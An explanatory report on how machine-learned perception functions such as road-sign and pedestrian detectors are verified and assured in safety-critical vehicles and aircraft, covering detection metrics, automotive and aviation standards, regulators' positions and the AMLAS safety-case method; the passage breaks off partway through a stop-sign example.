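# Verifying and testing machine-learned perception in safety-critical systems

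## What a machine-learned perception function is and what its verification must show

A perception function is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "stop sign, 60 metres ahead". Trained neural networks increasingly do this in cars, aircraft, trains and medical devices, where they pick out pedestrians in a camera image, a runway ahead of a landing aircraft or a tumour in a scan. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them step by step until the outputs on a large set of example images come close to the labels people have attached to those images, known as the ground truth.

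The machine learning (ML) component is the trained model together with the data processing it needs to run. The encompassing system is the vehicle, aircraft or device that uses the component's output. Verifying the component means collecting evidence that it meets its requirements. Those requirements apply only within an operational design domain (ODD), the stated roads, weather, light and speeds in which the makers intend the system to work.

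### From the camera to the brakes

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes the processing chain in an automated car that has to recognise road signs. A video camera supplies frames. Pre-processing evens out the light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes each image, and can reject a frame that is too dark or has dead pixels. A detector then draws a box around each object, and a classifier labels the box. These results join data from other channels in an object database, where tracking software estimates each object's position and path from one frame to the next. A decision component selects an action using only the database, and actuators apply the brakes. An object missing from the database therefore cannot trigger braking.

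A detector error can leave an object out of the database, add one that is not there, or put a real one in the wrong place. How many missed detections the system can tolerate depends on every component after the detector. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculated this for a car approaching a stopped vehicle from 40 km/h. Their detector handles ten frames a second, so at 40 km/h the car covers 1.11 metres per frame. The car keeps braking until the tracker drops the stopped vehicle, which takes nine consecutive misses. It then stops braking and may speed up. In the worst case that Salay and colleagues found, this happens 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle, and 0.48 seconds later (five frames, rounded up) even emergency braking would be too late to prevent a crash. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses. The pattern of misses also matters, because two separate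 runs of nine, 18 in all, do no harm.

Other systems have less margin for error. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulated highway driving in which the vehicle ahead briefly disappeared from the perception output. Gaps of more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The vehicle had reappeared by then, but the controller treated it as a new object and began to brake 0.6 seconds late on average.

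Phantom objects do a different kind of harm, because the car brakes for nothing and the driver behind may run into it. A misplaced object can have the same effect, as when the software applies a sign meant for an exit lane to the motorway itself. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure a phantom by the speed the car loses to it and a missed object by the hardest braking it would then demand. On two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their chosen criticality thresholds. The share depends on those thresholds, but most errors are harmless by this measure, and a plain count does not separate them from the few that could kill someone.

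Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues argue in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the record of an April 2024 expert seminar, that safety is a property of the system, so a "safety metric" for an ML component is a contradiction in terms. Engineers can measure the component's performance, but they must still work out what that performance means for the vehicle.

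### Broken parts, coding faults and functional insufficiencies

A detector can miss a sign for several reasons. A cracked camera lens is a hardware fault, and pre-processing code that swaps the red and blue channels is a coding fault. Even when the hardware and code work as intended, the detector may miss a sign half covered in snow because its training images included few such signs. Engineers call this weakness a functional insufficiency. They call the snow a triggering condition because it turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour.

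The three can look the same from outside. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces missed detections to poor generalisation in the model, degraded input and components that are out of sync, and late detections to overloaded processors or inefficient software. Hawkins deals only with the insufficiencies and leaves hardware and coding faults to established automotive methods. This division is usual, and it makes machine learning a separate subject.

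The established methods work because engineers know how parts and programs fail. Hardware follows physical laws and conventional software follows logical ones, so testers know where to look. Troubitsyna and colleagues found no comparable theory for learned models. Learned models are also harder to repair. They have no faulty line of code to correct, so engineers usually retrain them, which can change behaviour elsewhere. One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) warned that small deviations in an ML component can lead to "complete degradation of the entire system" rather than just slightly worse results.

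### Why conventional software verification does not carry over

Programmers write aircraft control software from written requirements. Each requirement traces to particular lines of code and each line traces back to a requirement, so a reviewer can spot code that no requirement calls for. Testers derive their tests from the same requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests exercised. Under the strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a gap in the requirements or a function that should not be there.

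Verifying perception is difficult from the start because its requirements are hard to define precisely. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses the word "pedestrian" as an example. A dictionary defines it as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" fits the intention better, but the dictionary then defines that as a "human", which is also a loose term. A formal language does not solve this problem. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a logical definition of a pedestrian built from legs, a torso, arms and a head. To check that definition against an image, someone would have to define a leg in terms of pixels, which nobody can do completely.

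Developers use machine learning for such tasks because they cannot write down the rule. They collect examples instead, which partly replace a written specification. The *White Paper* concludes that the dataset must count as part of the specification and meet the same demands for correctness and completeness. No dataset can be complete, since nobody can photograph every street in every light. Training determines whatever behavior the examples leave open, without anyone choosing it.

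Traceability also fails for neural networks. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, compared neural network development with aviation's software standard and judged it practically impossible to trace individual weights to the functions they serve. A reviewer can read the weights but cannot point to the ones that implement "detect cyclists at dusk". Dmitriev and colleagues find a path to certification for low-criticality functions, where the standard does not require this level of tracing, but that path does not help with a detector that braking depends on.

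*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes the same point about traceability and adds that networks are non-deterministic, so repeated tests cannot confirm their behaviour. The second argument is weaker, because a network with frozen weights normally gives the same output for the same input. Testing is difficult because a correct answer on one image guarantees little about the answer on a slightly different one.

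Structural coverage is a poor test of a neural network because it is too easy to achieve. The program that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions in loops, with hardly any decisions, so every image passes through the same lines of code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single random input reached 100% code coverage. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which code coverage does not measure. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that a test set activates, and a version of MC/DC for groups of neurons. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that such tests can give indications of systematic errors, but objects that even schemes combining structural coverage with conventional combinatorial testing ignore the statistical nature of a network's output.

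Some neural networks can be verified exhaustively. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) deals with networks whose inputs form a finite grid and for which a formal rule gives the right answer at each point. A computer can compare the network's output with the rule at every point and correct any discrepancies. This is not possible for camera images, because even a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has about 10^2466 possible versions, and no formula gives the right answer for each. Verification of perception therefore relies mainly on tests with samples.

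### Which data for which purpose

Verification checks whether a component meets its requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements are the right ones. A detector may find every kind of pedestrian listed in its specification and pass verification. If the specification omits children on scooters, validation should reveal the omission.

Machine-learning practitioners use "validation" differently, which causes confusion. They use training data to set the model's weights, validation data to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training, and test data to score the model at the end. In practice, developers often look at that score, change the model and test again, so the test data begin to influence the model they are meant to evaluate. Safety engineers therefore want a verification dataset that the developers never see and that is used only to evaluate the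 finished model. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that a separate team write its own data requirements for this purpose and collect its own data.

### How a detector gets its score

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around a sign is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, a predicted box of the same size that lies 10 pixels too far to the right overlaps it by 9,000 pixels. The two boxes together cover 11,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.82. If the predicted box lies 50 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 5,000 pixels and the total area is 15,000, so the IoU is 0.33. With a common threshold of 0.5, the first prediction counts as correct,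 while the second counts as a false detection and the sign as missed.

In this example, the test images contain four real signs, A to D. The detector returns five boxes, which the table lists from highest to lowest confidence. At each row, precision is the share of detections so far that are real, and recall is the share of the four signs found so far.

| Rank | Confidence | What the box covers | Result | Precision | Recall |
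|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Sign A | hit | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Sign B | hit | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Advertising board | false | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | Sign C | hit | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | Sign D, IoU 0.33 | false | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Recall rises by 0.25 at ranks 1, 2 and 4, so AP = 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) = 0.69. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the curve. Research papers usually report mAP, the mean of the AP values over all object classes.

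A car's makers fix one operating point, the confidence at which the system accepts a detection. At 0.8, this detector raises no false alarms but misses half the signs. At 0.5, it finds three of the four but also reports the advertising board. The AP is 0.69 in both cases because it is calculated across all thresholds. None of these numbers depends on whether sign D was a stop sign just ahead or a parking notice across the street. For their stopped-car case, Salay and colleagues propose a narrower count that uses only frames from that driving situation and includes only misses of the vehicle directly ahead.

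### Two engineering traditions

The National Academies trace much of the difficulty to a divide between machine learning and safety engineering. Their committee's central finding is that the two fields have different methods, standards and cultures, and the committee saw minimal interaction between them.

Machine-learning research typically starts from an existing dataset and looks for a general method that scores well on it, so the data determine which conditions the model can handle. A safety engineer starts from the hazards and operating conditions, then specifies the data. Training usually minimises the average error, which favours common situations over rare ones. In safety work, a rare situation may need the strictest limit because its consequences are the worst, and the committee wants a required accuracy for each scenario. It also criticises the research community for evaluating models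 mostly on accuracy.

The committee illustrates the gap by comparing an error rate of 5%, which is excellent on the image benchmark ImageNet, with failure rates below 10^-9 for critical subsystems. The comparison is rough because the 5% counts errors per image, whereas safety engineers commonly state failure rates per hour of operation, and a single wrong frame seldom causes the vehicle to fail. Still, no plausible conversion closes the gap. The committee concludes that statistical learning alone cannot close it and that the larger system has to allow for uncertain perception, for instance by slowing down when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. Safety engineers, who traditionally remove uncertainty wherever they can, would also have to change their approach.

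### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It starts with a claim about the system and breaks it down into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a test result, an analysis or a record to support it. This supporting material is called assurance evidence, and its value depends entirely on the claim it supports.

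For perception, the weak point has been the middle of the chain, which links the detector's performance to the vehicle's safety. Salay and colleagues cite an earlier template with one sample claim that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate. Salay and colleagues propose connecting the two by multiplying how often a dangerous situation arises, how often the detector makes the relevant pattern of errors in it, and how often that pattern ends in a crash. Only the bottom step, from test results to an error rate, then relies on generalising from samples.

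Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied this scheme to a camera-based detector and the stopped-car situation. They first excluded two groups of conditions in which the detector was unreliable, one of them poor visibility on city streets on clear nights. For the remaining conditions, they estimated 0.23 hazardous misses per frame, with a margin for sampling error. They assumed that a stopped car appears every 500 metres and that every such miss causes a crash. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, that spacing gives 0.0022 encounters per frame. The product is 5.1 × 10^-4 per frame.

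At ten frames a second, that would allow about 18 crashes an hour if every missed frame caused one. The true rate would be far lower because one missed frame does not cause a crash, but to claim a lower rate, engineers must know how often misses come in long runs. The formula that Salay and colleagues use for their 14 misses treats each frame as independent. They also describe a case where independence fails, in which the surface of an oncoming car reflects badly and the same error recurs in frame after frame.

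## What the standards and regulators require

After estimating how often a detector fails, an engineer still has to find out what failure rate is acceptable and what other evidence an approval authority expects. Standards give far more detail on the evidence than on the acceptable rate. Most describe an agreed process, including the analyses to carry out, the tests to run and the records to keep. As assurance evidence, compliance shows that a team did this work and that an assessor can check it, but not how often the detector fails.

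### Road vehicles

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main functional safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software. Engineers first list the hazards that a malfunction could cause, then rate each one by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could regain control. These ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. A verification engineer then produces the reviews, analyses and test reports that show whether the hardware and software meet the resulting safety requirements.

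ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. At ASIL D, they should violate a safety goal less than once in 10^8 hours. The standard has no such target for software and instead recommends methods for each level, including structural coverage, which a neural network reaches with almost any input.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, explain why ISO 26262 does not suit perception. They describe the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. ISO 26262 starts from a description of the intended function and covers only deviations from it. If the description does not say that the car must slow down for potholes, hitting one at full speed is not a malfunction. Werling and colleagues also object to the principle that engineers must resolve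 every error they find. A requirement might be to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre along the road. No current perception system meets this every time, and further testing will always find another case in which it fails.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers functional insufficiencies, including weak specifications as well as weak performance. Engineers sort driving scenarios into four areas by whether the scenario is known and whether the system is safe in it. A clean stop sign in daylight is known and safe. A sign half covered in snow is unknown and unsafe until a tester or an accident reveals the problem. It is then known and unsafe, and engineers can retrain the detector or exclude snowfall from the operational design domain. The fourth area contains scenarios that nobody has considered but that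 the system would handle correctly.

The aim is to shrink both unsafe areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. The verification engineer produces a list of insufficiencies and triggering conditions, test results for the known unsafe scenarios, and an argument that few unknown ones remain. The argument is the hardest part because engineers cannot count scenarios they have not identified. The manufacturer also has to choose an acceptance criterion, such as fewer injuries than human drivers cause, and decide how much testing would show that the system meets it, because ISO 21448 specifies neither.

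### The AI lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to trained models. A PAS (publicly available specification) requires less formal agreement than a full ISO standard. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for anyone to write detailed process or product requirements that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument, and most of the document's 172 pages cover the material for that argument.

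Nine clauses each end with a list of work products, the documents that a team must be able to show. They cover the following:

- the management of AI safety and the assurance argument itself
- the safety requirements for the AI system, with their metrics and thresholds
- the choice of model and architecture
- the datasets, from a safety analysis of the data to their maintenance
- tests of the component, its integration and the complete AI system
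- a safety analysis of the errors that testing reveals
- plans for field monitoring, retraining and renewed approval
- grounds for trusting the training software and other tools.

The requirements matter most, because the later tests can only be as demanding as they are. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs that engineers use to derive them under PAS 8800: the functional requirements, the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers have allocated to the AI system, the definition of its input space, desirable properties such as robustness, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation. For a stop-sign detector, the input space definition would have to state which countries' signs, what distances and how much dirt or snow the model must handle. PAS 8800 has a section on designing thresholds and an annex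 of typical performance metrics, but the annex is informative rather than mandatory, and each project decides what recall to require for stop signs.

The function determines how many of the three documents apply. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a model that estimates how much charge remains in a battery. Only ISO 26262 and PAS 8800 apply to this model, because it doesn't rely on complex sensors to interpret its surroundings. All three apply to a camera-based detector. ISO 26262 covers a cracked lens, ISO 21448 covers the detector's trouble with snow, and PAS 8800 covers the shortage of snowy training images that caused the trouble.

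PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 leave a gap in the guidance for anyone who has to set a pass mark. PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to engineers working on the whole vehicle. According to Werling and colleagues, it therefore relies on someone having already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. ISO 21448 recommends this step for higher levels of automation but is vague about how to do it. Salay and colleagues tried to fill this gap with their calculation for a stopped car.

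The gap matters less where a driver supervises the car. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system. A driver could not control a sudden, violent steering movement even with both hands on the wheel, so engineers cap the steering force, which requires no perception. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so the manufacturer might accept one such failure in 1,000 hours, a rate that ordinary road tests can demonstrate. At Level 3 the driver is not watching, so the perception function has to be reliable enough without the driver's corrections.

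### Safety cases, type approval and new editions

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products (2023 edition, cited in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, 2025), starts from the complete vehicle. It requires a safety case and lists in detail the topics that the case must either address or justify omitting. Independent assessors then review the safety case. Manufacturers must also define indicators that would show if a claim in the safety case is false once the vehicles are in service. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for the vehicle or its detector. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, and one of its annexes applies PAS 8800 to them.

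UN Regulation No. 157 (2020) was the first binding international regulation for Level 3 driving. For type approval, the approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety documents and tests the car on a track and on the road. In situations such as another car cutting in, the automated car must avoid the crashes that a competent and careful human driver would avoid. This driver is taken to start braking 0.75 seconds after perceiving the risk. This limits how late the whole system may react, but the manufacturer still has to divide the available time and the permissible errors between camera, detector, tracker and brakes.

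All the main ISO documents are under revision. ISO lists PAS 8800 as due for revision. In March 2026 it abandoned a plan for a second part of the specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), and on 7 October it registered the start of a successor planned as a full International Standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the terms. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts can refine them for machine learning. At ISO's usual pace, neither part will appear before 2028.

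A second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. One of its parts, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), became a draft standard in October. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the third edition would be published in 2027, with its software part adapted to machine learning.

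The metrics are at an even earlier stage. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) records that work on an ISO technical report of that name began on 2 June 2026. A technical report gives information but sets no requirements, so manufacturers will still choose their own thresholds after it appears.

### Assurance levels in aviation

Aviation regulators set permissible failure probabilities for an aircraft's functions, not for its software. Engineers first work out the worst effect a failure could have. That effect determines the permissible probability and the development assurance level, which sets how rigorously the team must work. The table gives the values for large aeroplanes, along with the structural coverage that testers must achieve under the software standard (DO-178C in the United States, ED-12C in Europe).

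| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Permissible probability per flight hour | Structural coverage of software | Within the draft ML standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | below 10^-9 | MC/DC | no |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | below 10^-7 | every decision | no |
| C | Major, with a significant increase in crew workload | below 10^-5 | every statement | yes |
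| D | Minor | below 10^-3 | none | yes |
| E | No effect on safety | none | none | no need |

Developers of level A software must show that they have met 71 objectives for planning, requirements, coding, testing and record-keeping, compared with 26 at level D. They do not demonstrate that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Aviation regulators have long accepted this evidence about the development process in place of a measured failure rate, and they now have to decide whether the same kind of evidence is enough for a trained model.

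### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a 2024 concept paper. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but it can apply those objectives to individual certification projects. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, the planned work that gives confidence that a team has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new inputs and withstand disturbances.

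Engineers traditionally draw a development project as a V. The left side runs down from the system's requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through tests of larger and larger parts. For machine learning, the V becomes a W. In the first V, engineers define what the model must do and in which conditions, collect and check the data, train the model and verify it on data not used in training. In the second V, they convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, verify it there and integrate it with the rest of the system.

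The middle peak of the W separates the trained model from the version that runs on the aircraft. Developers train the model on powerful computers, often with software unsuitable for an aircraft, and then compress or translate it for much smaller hardware, which can change its output. A runway detector that met its requirements in the laboratory might place the runway's edge a few pixels further left after conversion. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA wants applicants to document every such conversion and show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour. If the hardware later changes, applicants must reassess which evidence still holds.

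Applicants must also define performance metrics, check the quality and coverage of their data, test robustness and record how they produced each version of the model. One objective is to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on its development data. EASA has not set the size of these limits, and it has funded research into how to establish them in practice.

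EASA also assigns applications to AI levels, which describe how people and the machine share the work. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works in a team with one, and Level 3 is advanced automation. These levels are easy to confuse with assurance levels, which describe how severe a failure would be. A Level 1 system that only gives advice may still need a high assurance level if a pilot could crash by following wrong advice.

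At first, EASA will accept only models trained on labelled examples before deployment, and only where the items containing them need neither assurance level A nor B. That rules out a detector whose error alone could cause a crash during an automatic landing. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that placing a model inside a larger, less critical system does not by itself lower the required level.

EASA is preparing binding rules on AI in aviation. It published its first proposal in November 2025, with general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as preparation for requirements on AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses as of September, and that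 a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

Meanwhile, the guidance is developing faster than the rules. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. It also covers Level 3 applications, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

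### The draft standard for airborne machine learning

EASA and its US counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), do not normally write the detailed method of compliance alone. For software, both accept a standard that an international committee wrote. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE has been working on an equivalent for machine learning, designated ED-324 / ARP6983.

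The basic unit in SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is the ML constituent, an ML component that can contain several models and that engineers treat as a single entity for assurance. For a runway detector, this would include the code that resizes each camera image and the code that turns the network's raw output into a runway position. The boundary matters because a sound model can still fail when the processing around it supplies an image in the wrong format. Established standards still apply to the aircraft's systems above the constituent and to the software and hardware below it.

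The first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. The committee describes the level C limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B. In practice, the limit excludes the perception functions that most affect safety, although a detector that supports an alert pilot may still qualify.

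Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee still planned to hold a second ballot in March 2026 and publish in June. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee has also moved its target for publishing worked use cases from mid-2026 to June 2027. Until then, applicants will have to interpret the objectives largely without official examples.

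### Rules across industries and in European law

Some documents apply to AI in safety functions in any industry. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 is meant to make developers aware of the risks, available methods and constraints. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards suffice for the first, the second needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods for the third. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a later project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which goes further. One part contains requirements for AI inside a safety function and for conventional safety functions that supervise an AI system, and two further parts will contain guidance and examples.

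Rail has a longer history of using safety cases and numerical safety targets. Under the European standard EN 50129, a supplier must present a safety case for a signalling system, and the strictest safety integrity level corresponds to fewer than 10^-8 dangerous failures an hour. The 2011 rail software standard, EN 50128, mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it at all four safety integrity levels. A successor replaced EN 50128 in 2023, but the 2011 text shows that the established rules gave little guidance to developers of machine-learned obstacle detectors for trains.

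US rules for medical imaging put more weight on results. For software that marks suspicious areas in an image, the FDA, the US medical regulator, requires test results showing that the device helps people read the images better. The manufacturer must report measures such as sensitivity, the medical term for recall, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears. The regulation sets no universal minimum for either, but it requires the device and its user to be tested together. This is easier to do in radiology, where people can read the same scans with and without the software, than in driving, where exactly the same traffic never recurs.

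As adopted, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 applied its requirements for high-risk systems directly to many AI-based medical devices. Cars, aircraft and trains already have their own approval laws, so the Act instead obliges the EU to take its requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The requirements include risk management, data governance, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act does not define for tasks such as finding a runway. EASA presents its first proposal as a response to these requirements.

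The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed amendments to the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation. The final version came into force in July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

### Whether process can stand in for measured performance

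The FAA has objected to the emphasis of the draft aviation standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that the committee concentrates on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the deployed model and show that the model meets them:

- how closely its output agrees with the expected output
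- how it behaves both inside and outside its operational design domain
- what error to expect in use
- how much statistical confidence the evidence supports
- how strongly the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs.

In its presentation, the committee calls its approach performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds. It also states that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These two positions are compatible only if "correct" means that the model reached its threshold. A runway detector that misses one image in a hundred would then be correct if its requirement allows two misses in a hundred, and incorrect if it allows none. The threshold has to come from an analysis of the aircraft, not from the process for developing the model.

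There is still a reasonable case for requiring a disciplined development process. Tests sample only a few of the situations a system will meet, and such a process can reveal errors that no test triggered, such as a batch of wrongly labelled images or a missing weather condition. The long service record of conventional aviation software supports this reasoning, but trained models have no comparable record in critical functions, which is one reason for EASA's limits. Models developed through a rigorous process may fail less often, but nobody can yet infer a model's failure rate from the number of objectives its team has met.

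Werling and colleagues argue for measurement and show how design can make it practical. In their simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. With an allowance for the small sample, their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake only if two or more sensors miss at once. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of this is about (1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1002², or 1.1 × 10^-5. Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same figure.

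The reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that heavy spray blinds two of them together in one encounter in 10,000. The probability of failure would then be about ten times higher, yet about nine in ten test campaigns of 1,000 encounters would contain no such case. This is why BMW's framework includes a separate analysis of dependent failures. The framework also needs encounters that represent real traffic. An assessor can judge that only from records of how the team chose and collected them, so a measured rate can't replace process evidence either.

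The FAA's first agreed example required both. Collins Aerospace, the employer of one of Bezzecchi's co-authors, developed a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results for the finished model. The FAA approved this as a means of compliance at level D. But the network only gives advice and does not interpret camera images, so the project does not show how much measured performance the FAA would require of a detector that an aircraft relies on to find the runway.

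## Two published safety cases, followed step by step

PAS 8800 leaves each project to build its own assurance argument. Researchers at the University of York have published a method for building one, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Two worked examples show the result: a stop-sign detector from the British standards body BSI, and SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in simulation.

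### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages that run alongside the development of an ML component. In each stage the team fills in an argument pattern, a reusable outline of claims with blanks for the project's details. The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing a safety case, with separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and justifications. The full method involves 34 artefacts, including requirements, datasets, logs, test results and the arguments themselves.

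| Stage | What the team does | Top claim of the argument pattern | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Identifies the safety requirements that fall to the component | The component meets them in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component |
| 2. Requirements | Translates them into performance and robustness requirements for the model | The model satisfies the requirements from stage 1 | Expert reviews or simulation |
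| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks three datasets | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Data checks and a log of how the team made the data |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and picks one | The development of the model is sufficient | Internal test results and a development log |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data its developers have not seen | The model satisfies each requirement from stage 2 | Verification results and log |
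| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model and plans for its errors | The requirements from stage 1 still hold in the complete system | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour |

In the first stage, the team states what the system must do without using machine-learning terms. For example, it might require the detector to identify pedestrians at a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. In the second stage, the team turns this into testable requirements, such as a position error of at most five pixels and an accuracy of at least 0.93 for people in any pose. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on one measure, because a system can reach its target and still behave in unintended ways. Some errors are also worse than others, such as reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph rather than as 30 mph.

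The developers never see the verification data. The people who collect it look for realistic ways to make the model fail, including combinations of conditions that are rare in ordinary driving.

To fill the verification pattern, the team writes one requirement into the top claim. If it relies on testing, it then has to support four narrower claims:

- the testers worked independently of the developers
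- the results meet the requirement
- the test data were sufficient to check the requirement's intent
- the test platform adequately represents the one in the vehicle.

The results and the verification log support the first three, but Hawkins and colleagues leave the fourth for each team to work out. A team can also use formal proofs, alone or alongside tests, if it can justify the properties it proves.

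Like PAS 8800, AMLAS assumes that the engineers responsible for the vehicle have given the component the right safety requirements. Evidence for that belongs in the safety case for the complete system. SACE, York's later guidance on whole-system safety cases, has eight stages and sits above AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

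### From missed signs to three requirements

Hawkins wrote the BSI example to illustrate PAS 8800, but its steps closely match those of AMLAS as far as verification. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also uses a road-sign detector to explain AMLAS.

The derivation starts with a safety analysis of the vehicle, which sets a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of signs the car is expected to pass in that distance gives a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives no figures for this step, but if the limit were one miss per 1,000 miles and the car passed 200 stop signs in that distance, it could miss 0.5% of them.

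The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the system's designers decide how many detections the car needs before it acts. They also work out how early it needs them, from its top speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road. From these factors Hawkins derives three safety requirements (SR):

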